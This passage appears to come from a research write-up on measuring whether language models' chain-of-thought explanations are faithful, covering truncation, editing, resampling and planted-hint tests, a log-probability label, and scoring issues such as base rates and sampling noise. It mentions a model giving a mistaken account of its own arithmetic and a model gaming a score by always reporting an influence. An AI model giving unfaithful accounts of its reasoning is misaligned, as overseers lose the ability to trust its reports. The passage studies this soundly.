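If a prompt defines confidence as certainty that the reasoning is correct, the model's stated confidence can't be read as confidence that the explanation is faithful. To elicit that, we would need to ask the model a separate question about an event that someone can check. The existing tests suggest several such questions, each with its own labels.

| Question for the model | How to obtain the label | Main weakness |
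|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change without this step and all later ones? | Cut the chain before the step | Doesn't isolate the step |
| Would the answer change if the numbers in this step did? | Edit the step | The edited text may be unnatural |
| Did this step make the answer more likely? | Resample from before and after it | Misses steps the model would almost always write |
| Did anything unmentioned change the answer? | Remove a planted hint | Covers only planted influences |

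For the first question, *LIFT* (2025) prints a graded version of the label, based on a measure by Lanham and colleagues. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the steps, *q* is the question and *a* is the answer, the label for step *i* is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

If cutting the chain lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the label is log 3, or about 1.10. To score a stated probability against this label, a researcher would have to choose a threshold above which the step counts as influential.

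With yes-or-no labels of this kind, a researcher could compute the Brier score in the same way as for correctness. But influential steps may be rare, in which case stating the same low confidence for every step would be hard to beat. When Zhao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems, only 6.4% of the steps had a score above 0.3. If those were the influential ones, stating 6.4% for every step would give a Brier score of 0.06. The AUROC within each explanation would show whether the model could distinguish the influential steps from the others.

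The labels also take a lot of compute to produce, and they are noisy. With 50 completions before a step and 50 after it, the difference between two probabilities near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.10. Du and colleagues used 50 completions at each point and reduced the noise by looking for lasting shifts across the whole chain. For hidden influences, some prompts should contain hints that don't affect the model's answer, and others should contain no hint. Otherwise a model could score well by always reporting an influence.

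None of these studies asked a model for such a confidence, so we don't know whether models could give a useful one. A model that rates its explanation only by rereading it has the same information as Du and colleagues' judges, who did worst on explanations with right answers. To do better, it would need some access to how it reached the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59, which is a reason to doubt that models have such access.
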